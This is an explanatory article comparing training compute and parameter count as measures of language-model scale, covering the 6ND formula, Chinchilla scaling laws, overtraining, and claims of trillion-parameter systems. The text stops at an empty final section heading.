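# Training compute versus parameter count as the measure of AI model scale

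## What parameters and training compute are

The scale of an AI model usually means either its parameter count, which is how many learned numbers it stores, or its training compute, which is how much arithmetic was used to learn them. Between about 2018 and 2021, researchers and journalists generally ranked models by parameter count. Since then, training compute has taken over much of that role in research and in law. A short formula connects the two, but a model can be large by one measure and not by the other.

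Most of the models in question are language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. The ratio varies with the text, and the web pages collected for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) came to 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens. The model's loss measures its average prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If the probability is always one half, the loss is about 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions, and training adjusts the numbers inside the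 model to reduce it.

### Where a transformer keeps its parameters

Those adjustable numbers are the parameters, also called weights. Almost all of them sit in matrices, and the basic operation of a neural network is to multiply a matrix by a list of inputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2\\ -1 & 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

The six numbers on the left are parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever the input. The 2, 1 and 3 are inputs, which change with every token. To get the 8 and the 4, a computer multiplies each parameter by one input and adds the product to a running total. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, the unit of compute, so each parameter takes two FLOP and all six take twelve.

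Large language models are nearly all transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of *d* numbers (*d* is the model's width) and passes the list through a stack of layers. The conversion uses an embedding table, which holds one row of *d* weights for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer then has two parts. In attention, the list for one token takes in information from the lists for other tokens; this part uses four matrices of *d* by *d* weights. In the feed-forward part, one matrix widens the list to 4*d* numbers and another shrinks it back to *d*, which takes 8*d*² weights. A layer therefore has about 12*d*² weights, and Kaplan and colleagues give the size of the whole model as

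$$N \approx 12 \times n_{\text{layer}} \times d^2$$

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 173.9 billion parameters. Embeddings for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and for 2,048 positions in the text add roughly 0.6 billion, and the sum matches the 174.6 billion that Brown and colleagues use in their compute calculation. The published figure is rounded to 175 billion.

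Embeddings add little to the parameter count of a model that size, but they make up about a third of the 125 million parameters in the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of *N* because the relation between size and loss was cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included them in their later study of the same question. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this mismatch in detail. "Number of parameters" therefore has more than one definition, and the choice can noticeably change the count for small models.

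### From parameters to training compute

Training runs each token through the network twice, once forward and once backward. The forward pass is the multiplication described above and takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. It produces a prediction, and the loss measures how wrong that prediction is.

The backward pass works out how to change every weight so as to reduce the loss. Take a single weight *w* that multiplied an input *x*. From the layer above comes a number *g*, the rate at which the loss changes when this layer's output changes. Two things have to come out of it:

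- The gradient for the weight itself, which is *g* times *x*. The computer adds it to the gradients for the same weight from the other tokens in the batch. One multiplication, one addition.
- The gradient for the input, which is *g* times *w*. The layer below needs it in order to do its own share of the work, and the computer sums it over all the outputs that *x* fed into. Again one multiplication and one addition.

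That makes 4 FLOP backward, 6 in all. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Scaling*, a university lecture, count the six off one at a time for a single weight; How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, reaches the same total with whole matrices. Nothing in the argument is particular to language, and *TESSERA v2* (2026) applies the same count to a model of satellite data. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, training compute is

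$$C \approx 6ND$$

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues use the unrounded parameter count, 174.6 billion, and get 3.14 × 10²³. A machine that sustained a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do this much computation.

The formula 6*ND* is an approximation, and its largest omission is part of attention. Besides multiplying by its four matrices, attention compares each token with the others in its context, which takes arithmetic but uses no parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the ratio of this arithmetic to the rest as about *T*/(8*d*), where *T* is the context length in tokens and *d* is the model's width. For GPT-3, with a context of 2,048 tokens, the ratio is at most 2 percent. For a model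 with a width of about 8,000, it reaches 1 at around 64,000 tokens, and in longer contexts 6*ND* omits more than half of the arithmetic.

Other departures are smaller. The first layer can skip the gradient for its input because there is no layer below it. The optimizer, which updates the weights, needs a few operations for each parameter, but it runs once per batch, and a GPT-3 batch had 3.2 million tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in machine learning, puts the ratio of backward to forward compute at 2 to 1 for most layers when batches are large, and at up to 3 to 1 when they are small. Developers short of memory also discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which can add up to one more forward pass and raise the factor from 6 to as much as 8. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), an attempt to estimate the emissions of thousands of published models, gives 5 to 8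 as the factor's usual range and uses 6 as its baseline.

The formula's most important assumption is that every token uses every parameter. This is about right for a dense model, which uses nearly all its parameters on each token. Brown and colleagues halved the factor to 3 for T5, a Google model whose two halves each handle a different part of the text, so each token uses only about half the parameters. The formula overstates compute far more for a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a small part of the network.

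### What a parameter costs in memory

Parameters also take up memory. At the usual 16-bit precision, each one takes 2 bytes, so GPT-3's 175 billion parameters need 350 gigabytes. *Transformer Math 101* (2023), a guide by the research group EleutherAI, lists 4 bytes per parameter at 32-bit precision and 1 byte at 8-bit precision, which often does the model little harm.

Training needs much more memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the memory used with Adam, the standard optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each of the averages, or 16 bytes in total. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same convention. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters,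 fits in 3 gigabytes once trained but needs at least 24 during training. GPT-3 needs 2.8 terabytes, the full memory of 35 Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass. For GPT-2, these took about 60 gigabytes with 32 texts of a thousand tokens in each batch, or about 8 if the machine recomputed most of them instead of storing them.

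Those 16 bytes don't depend on the amount of training text, *D*. Doubling *D* with *N* fixed doubles the training compute but doesn't change the memory needed for the parameters. Memory therefore limits only *N*, while a compute budget limits the product of *N* and *D*.

### How size became the headline number

People use measures of scale for different purposes. A researcher would like to predict how capable a model will be before paying to train it. Whoever funds the training wants to know the cost, which can be estimated directly from compute. Farhadi and Pratt convert the 5.48 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Meta's LLaMA into 380,555 processor-hours at ideal speed, or about $1.5 million, though the run actually took over a million processor-hours. Someone comparing two models wants to know whether one has a better design or just had more resources.

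Regulators need a threshold they can set in advance, and the European Union sets its thresholds in compute. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the number of parameters is also among the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this is the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula above, a model of that size reaches 10²³ FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3 has 175 times as many parameters but took only about three times as much compute to train.

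In 2019, developers competed to build models with more parameters, and hardly anyone would have measured scale by training compute. Brown and colleagues list the successive parameter counts in their introduction: 100 million, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion, 17 billion, and then their own 175 billion. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that language models grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018 and by another five in the next four years.

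There were decent reasons to measure scale by parameter count. The count follows from the design, so a developer knows it before training starts and can state it in one figure. A larger count was also evidence of technical progress, because memory limited model size. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that the simplest way of spreading training over many processors ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on the 32-gigabyte hardware of the time. Research on scaling also favored larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a developer with a growing budget should spend most of the increase on size, with the best *N* rising as the 0.73 power of compute and the data growing only slowly.

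Many developers followed the advice, and as a result parameter count worked quite well as a stand-in for compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind study by Hoffmann and colleagues, lists the largest dense models of the period, and most of them had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. When *D* is the same for everyone, *C* is just a constant times *N*, and ranking models by size gives the same order as ranking them by compute. The agreement lasts only as long as the data stays put:

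| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.355 billion | 2,000 billion | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 1,400 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |

Brown and colleagues pointed out the first pair. RoBERTa-Large, from 2019, has between an eighth and a seventh of the parameters of the model in the second row, but took nearly the same compute because it was trained on far more text. At the other end of the table, LLaMA has less than a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's Gopher and took slightly more compute to train. By April 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was complaining of "way too much focus on parameter count", according to VentureBeat. He compared it to chipmakers'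 race for gigahertz in the 1990s and 2000s.

Training compute alone does not determine how well a model performs. Farhadi and Pratt gave their students an example: training a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 60 billion parameters on half a trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, for the same compute, a smaller model trained on more data can perform better. When two models differ in both parameter count and training compute, which measure is the better guide to what they can do?

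## Why compute predicts a dense model's loss better than its size does

For dense models this question has a fairly exact answer, because researchers have measured how the loss depends on parameters and data together. The formula most of them start from appeared in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would give most next tokens a probability below one. The size term, with *N* in it, is the price of having a limited number of parameters, and it would still be there after unlimited training. The data term, with *D* in it, is the price of stopping after *D* tokens. The other letters are constants that someone has to fit to real training runs, and they hold only for a given design, dataset and way of cutting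 text into tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted them to data from the original runs and got

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Doubling the parameters reduces the size term by about 21 percent, and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by about 22 percent. Neither change affects the other term.

### Fixing the size, then fixing the compute

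A model with 70 billion parameters has a size term of 0.081 however long it trains. Its data term falls from 0.132 after 300 billion tokens to 0.075 after 1.4 trillion and 0.032 after 15 trillion, which lowers the predicted loss from 2.031 to 1.930. The parameter count doesn't reflect any of this change. More parameters can also make up for missing data only up to a point. An infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would still have a predicted loss of 1.949, and the 70-billion-parameter model gets below that after a little over 4 trillion tokens.

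Now fix the compute instead. Since *C* is about 6*ND*, *D* is *C*/(6*N*), and the law becomes

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

*N* now appears twice. A larger model has a smaller size term, but it uses up the budget on fewer tokens and its data term grows. Here is the result for 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the budget that Hoffmann and colleagues give for DeepMind's Gopher:

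| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 96 trillion | 0.357 | 0.016 | 2.190 |
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.015 |
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
| 1,000 billion | 96 billion | 0.032 | 0.200 | 2.050 |

So compute determines only the lowest loss a developer can reach, here 1.974, and reaching it requires choosing the right size. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to *N* to zero shows that the best *N* grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), which is 0.51 with these constants. With the best *N*, the loss above *E* is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of that excess.

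Compute predicts loss well mainly because, at a fixed compute budget, loss is quite insensitive to model size near the optimum. Suppose the ratio of training tokens to parameters could be anything from 1 to 200. If we know only that a model has 70 billion parameters, its predicted loss could lie anywhere in a range 0.19 wide. If we know only that its training compute was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the range is 0.02. This range is narrower because training on more tokens with the same compute requires a smaller model, so much of the reduction in the loss formula's data term is offset by an increase in its parameter term. There is no such offset when model size is fixed.

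### How the advice on splitting a budget changed

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in *N*, so that doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5 percent, but only for models with enough data. They warned of diminishing returns when either *N* or *D* grows while the other stays fixed. But they misjudged how to divide compute between the two. In their experiments, large models learned more from each token, so the best use of a compute budget seemed to be to train a very large model and stop well before it had finished improving. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

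Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. The first took the lowest loss that any training curve had reached at each level of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and estimated which size gave the lowest loss. The third fitted the formula above. The best *N* grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, against Kaplan's 0.73. Size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when the budget grows tenfold, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The team also trained one model of each recommended size at 10²¹ FLOP. Theirs, with 2.80 billion parameters, finished with a lower loss than the 4.74-billion-parameter model based on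 Kaplan's rule.

The fitted formula had a flaw. Its published constants implied around 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained its final model on 20. The confidence interval on the exponent was also so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the raw results, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colors of the dots in a published graph. Their fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter and agreed with DeepMind's other two methods. One of DeepMind's lead authors then explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding also added error, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run.

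Even the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention a study by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which better data favored a lower ratio. The ratio of 20 to 1 is a rule of thumb that is least certain for the most expensive models.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the new rule by training a second model, Chinchilla, on roughly the same compute budget as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula 6*ND* gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, though Hoffmann and colleagues mention a more detailed count of 6.3 × 10²³ for Gopher.

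Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent over 62 tasks to Gopher's 54.4, and did worse on only four. On the harder half of RACE, a reading test, Chinchilla scored 82.3 and Gopher 71.6. Some gaps were small. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a short passage, Chinchilla scored 80.8 and Gopher 79.2.

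The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. The typical probability assigned to the right token rises only from 13.5 to 13.9 percent, yet benchmark scores rose by several points. The difference in compute explains less than a third of the gap in predicted loss. If Gopher had been trained on enough extra text to match Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, its predicted loss would be 1.992.

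Two other large models of the time make the comparison more informative. The losses are again what the formula predicts, as if all four had trained on DeepMind's data:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.995 |
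| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |

Ranking Chinchilla, Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG by size puts the best model, Chinchilla, last. Ranking them by compute is better because it puts Chinchilla above Gopher and GPT-3, but it still puts Megatron-Turing NLG first. That model has 530 billion parameters and used nearly 50% more training compute than Chinchilla, but it was trained on only 270 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat it on all but one of the few tests that allow a direct comparison, mostly by small margins.

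Gopher and Chinchilla are only one pair of large runs, and they differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla used a newer version of the optimizer, which improved results in a smaller test, and a slightly different vocabulary. It was also trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. DeepMind gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench for that reason. These differences seem unlikely to explain a ten-point gap on BIG-bench, but DeepMind did not run the comparison at intermediate sizes to check.

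### What counts as a parameter

Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the disagreement between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Chinchilla's to the omission of the embedding table from Kaplan's parameter count, *N*, combined with the small size of the models his team studied.

In a transformer of fixed proportions, the parameters in the layers grow as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows in proportion to the width. The embeddings' share of the parameters therefore shrinks from most of the total in a tiny model to very little in a big one. Pearce and Song estimate that embeddings make up half of the total when the layers hold about 10 million parameters. Kaplan's models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, so embeddings made up most of the parameters in many of them.

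Leaving out the embedding table distorts the trend. Among the smallest models, a thousandfold rise in the remaining parameters is only a tenfold rise in the total, so the size term appears to fall with an exponent of α/3 instead of α. Replacing α with α/3 in the formula for the best split, β/(α+β), raises the resulting exponent from 0.51 to 0.76. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range, using the Chinchilla law to generate the losses and Kaplan's method to count, and got exponents of 0.74 and 0.78 from two versions of the constants. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

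*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) repeated Kaplan's experiments and found three reasons why the results differed from Chinchilla's. Kaplan's team had left out the compute of the last layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Their warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the size of the weight updates gradually rises, was too long for small models. They also had not tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. With all three corrected, the results matched Chinchilla's closely. DeepMind had suspected that the cause was the schedule for shrinking the updates later in training, but the paper found that this was not essential.

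Chinchilla's own parameter counts are not entirely clear either. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 models from their published widths and depths, and none matched the published count. The differences averaged 7.4 percent and reached 15.2 percent. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four reproduces 44 of the 50 published counts. Refitting the scaling law with each of the three sets of counts made no real difference, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

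Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the constant *A* and shifts the best ratio equally at all compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count is worse, because it changes small models' counts proportionally far more than large ones'. Adding between minus 40 million and plus 40 million parameters moved the fitted α from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to drift with compute. Leaving embeddings out of the count is a similar kind of error.

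Compute has part of the same problem, because anyone who leaves embeddings out of *N* usually leaves them out of *C* too. The effect on large models is slight. For six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, DeepMind's full count of operations was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6*ND*.

### When size and data are far out of balance

The law adds its two terms together, which assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption at Meta and proposed a version with one more constant, *k*:

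$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

If *k* is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. On two large sets of training runs, the fitted *k* was between 0.31 and 0.45, and at those values extra data lowers the loss more in a large model than in a small one. The Chinchilla law fit the middle of the data well but was inaccurate when a large model had seen little text or a small one had seen a great deal. On the largest of Meta's own runs, which the team held out of the fit, its average error was 5.2 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for the new law. A 5 percent error on a loss of 2 is 0.1, about four times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. On the other set of runs, from an earlier study called Farseer, the improvement was negligible at the largest scale (from 2.5 to 2.3 percent) but clear for moderately larger models and datasets.

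Parameter count is still the worse predictor, because with any positive *k*, more data lowers the loss at a fixed size. A fixed compute budget also still has a best split between parameters and data, but the case for a constant ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is weaker. The best ratio falls as compute grows in the Farseer runs and rises in Meta's own runs, so Videau and colleagues attribute the direction to the particular data and design. DeepMind's original measurements are much closer to additive, and the new law predicts them about as well as the old one does, so the predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla still stand.

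### Overtraining

Most developers now deliberately ignore the 20-to-1 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also have to pay to run the model, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token processed, so a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Under the formula, a model with 35 billion parameters can match Chinchilla's predicted loss if it trains on about 3.6 trillion tokens. That takes 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30 percent more than Chinchilla used. But the smaller model uses 70 billion fewer FLOP for every token it processes after training, so after 2.5 trillion tokens it has saved as much compute as the extra training took. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, made this calculation in both FLOP and money, and concluded that developers who expect around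 a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. The case for training smaller models longer is stronger still when a model generates many answers to each question, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026).

Overtraining figures can be confusing because some give tokens per parameter and others give multiples of the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* puts Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, at about 290 times the recommended ratio. But 290 is the model's number of tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended ratio.

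Overtraining is now standard practice. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) includes a survey of 257 models, and the median dense model with fewer than a billion parameters had trained on about 6,800 tokens per parameter. The last column below uses the corrected Chinchilla formula to estimate what fraction of a model's training compute would have been enough for the same loss at the best split:

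| Tokens per parameter | Where it occurs | Compute needed at the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Gopher | 50% |
| 20 | Chinchilla | 100% |
| 210 | median, 10 to 100 billion parameters | 62% |
| 1,040 | median, 1 to 10 billion parameters | 28% |
| 6,800 | median, under 1 billion parameters | 8% |

The lower rows extrapolate the formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and they probably overstate the small models' performance. Sardana and colleagues found that scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios, which agrees with what Meta's team found about small models and data.

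Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, from 2024, is an extreme case. It has half a billion parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens, which *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) calculates is 1,200 times the Chinchilla amount. The same training compute, 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, could have trained a model with 17 billion parameters at the best split between parameters and tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.31 for Qwen2-0.5B and 2.08 for the larger model. At the best split, a model with 2.8 billion parameters could reach 2.31 with about a thirty-sixth of the compute. Alibaba didn't waste the rest, because the smaller model is very cheap to run. But anyone who judged Qwen2-0.5B by its training compute alone would greatly overestimate its performance.

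Compute's advantage over parameter count therefore depends on how widely developers' ratios vary. With ratios from 1 to 200, knowing the compute narrowed the predicted loss about nine times as much as knowing the size. If the range extends to 6,800, the spread is 0.09 at fixed compute and 0.22 at fixed size, so the advantage is little more than twofold. A compute figure for a dense model needs the number of tokens per parameter beside it. If that number is *r*, the two together give back both of the quantities in the law:

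$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{Cr}{6}}$$

With 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 69 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 tokens per parameter) or one with 9.6 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (1,040 tokens per parameter).

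## Why memory can hold more parameters than anyone can train

The same relation, solved for compute, gives the training bill for a model of any chosen size. A dense model with *N* parameters needs 20*N* tokens at the usual ratio of 20 to 1, so its training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

The memory a model needs grows only in proportion to *N*. The finished model takes 2 bytes per parameter, and training takes about 16. If a developer doubles the memory and fills it with parameters, the training compute quadruples, because every token passes through twice as many parameters and the larger model needs twice as many tokens.

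| Parameters | Memory when finished | Memory in training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 16 terabytes | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 20 terabytes | 160 terabytes | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 120 trillion | 240 terabytes | 1.9 petabytes | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |

Between the first row and the last, memory rises about 1,700-fold and compute about 2.9 million-fold. A hundred times the compute is enough to train only ten times the parameters. The factor of 120 is uncertain because the best ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain, but at any fixed ratio, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. At 4 tokens per parameter, the low end of the range for very large budgets, the model in the last row would still need 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

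### A machine for 120 trillion parameters

The last row is a claim about a real product from Cerebras, an American company that makes computer chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. Lie (2021), a co-founder of the company, said in *Announcing the Cerebras Architecture for Extreme-Scale AI* that one of its CS-2 computers could support models with up to 120 trillion parameters, when the largest models had about one trillion. Lie compared the figure to the number of synapses in the human brain.

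Processors usually hold the model in their own memory, so a large model needs many processors even when there is little work for them to do. Cerebras moved the weights to a separate store called MemoryX. In each training step, MemoryX sends the weights to the Cerebras CS-2 system one layer at a time, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. The CS-2 sends back the gradients, and MemoryX updates the weights.

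Hall, Schreiber and Lie, in *Training Giant Neural Networks Using Weight Streaming on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Systems*, budget 16 bytes per parameter and round up to 20 to leave room for a working copy. The largest MemoryX holds 2.4 petabytes, enough for 120 trillion parameters at 20 bytes each. The smallest holds 4 terabytes, and Cerebras rated it for 200 billion parameters, which also works out to 20 bytes each. So the 120 trillion figure is a storage capacity, stated in parameters.

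Training a dense model of that size at 20 tokens per parameter would take 2.4 quadrillion tokens. That is about 1.8 quadrillion words, or 225,000 words from every person alive, about two or three novels each. It is also 200 times the 12 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to train Qwen2-0.5B.

The compute is even further out of reach. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 1.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP needed here is about 170,000 times that threshold. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would suit a dense model with 2.9 trillion parameters, would still be 1,700 times too small. Companies already hesitate over far smaller runs, partly because they tie up chips for months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Hall and colleagues mention Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer. At its speed of 442 million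 billion operations per second, the full training run would take about 124,000 years.

Even moving the weights would be slow. A CS-2 can receive 1.2 terabits per second, so 240 terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes to arrive, and each training step needs them twice. With GPT-3's batch size of 3.2 million tokens, a year of training would cover about 32 billion tokens. Adding machines would allow larger batches but would not shorten a step, because each machine needs all the weights. Cerebras hoped to save time by skipping weights that are zero.

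Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told an interviewer at the time that the company had built the system with "synthetic parameters" and had not trained a model, because it makes infrastructure and no model of that size existed. He told VentureBeat that models had grown 1,000 times larger in two years and needed more than 1,000 times as much compute. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute would have grown a millionfold. Developers had avoided most of that increase by adding parameters much faster than training text.

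### What the record runs did

Other record claims from the same years also need a closer look, because "trained a model with *N* parameters" can mean three different things. The machine may only have had enough memory to hold the weights, gradients and running averages. It may have run a few training steps, which does test the hardware and software and measures their speed. Or it may have trained the model long enough to predict text well, and only this takes close to 120*N*² operations.

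In *ZeRO-Infinity*, Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) fitted 32 trillion parameters on 512 Nvidia V100 processors, about 50 times as many as the best earlier method could. At the 20 bytes per parameter that they allow for training, 32 trillion parameters need 640 terabytes, but the processors had only 16 terabytes of memory. The team moved data to ordinary computer memory and solid-state drives, and the drives alone could hold about 900 terabytes.

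Rajbhandari and colleagues report speeds for models of up to 20 trillion parameters, but no losses. The cluster's best sustained speed was a little over 25 million billion operations per second. At that speed, a dense model with 32 trillion parameters would need about 156,000 years of training. They conclude that processor memory no longer limits the size of a model, but that computers would have to become far more powerful before anyone could finish training one this large in an acceptable time.

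The largest figure is 174 trillion parameters. The South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese team trained a model of this size, called BaGuaLu, on the newest Sunway supercomputer. The abstract of the team's paper, *BaGuaLu*, more cautiously describes the work as the first "targeting" the training of brain-scale models on an entire exascale machine, which performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Fully training a dense model with 174 trillion parameters would take such a machine about 115,000 years, so the team did not complete a training run of that kind.

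In December 2024, Cerebras (2024) announced that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, had begun training a trillion-parameter model on a single machine. This went further than the 2021 claim. The researchers ran "initial training steps", saw the loss fall, and then spread the work over 16 machines, which made it 15.3 times faster. But loss falls quickly at the start of almost any training run, and the announcement gives neither the final loss nor the number of training tokens. Fully training a dense model of that size would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 380 times as much as GPT-3 took.

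The longest of these runs was at Alibaba, where Lin, Yang and colleagues (*M6-10T*, 2021) trained a 10-trillion-parameter model for about ten days on 512 V100s. The model was a mixture of experts, so only a small part of it processed each token, and 120*N*² greatly overstates the compute it needed.

The team also saved time by training in two stages. In the first, all 48 layers used the same weights, so the machines stored only about 210 billion parameters and finished a step in 14 seconds. The team then copied those weights into 48 separate layers and let each copy change on its own. Most of the weights no longer fitted in the processors' memory, and a step took about 180 seconds. The step times imply that roughly 11,000 of the run's 15,000 steps belonged to the first stage, when the model had about a fiftieth of its final 10 trillion parameters.

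The model did reach a lower loss than Alibaba's earlier one-trillion-parameter model after the same number of training examples, but Lin and colleagues left open whether it would do better on actual tasks. It had also trained on very little text for its size. If each example had 512 tokens, as in the team's smaller tests, 15,000 steps with 8 examples per processor would cover at most about 31 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3.

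### Why untrained parameters add nothing

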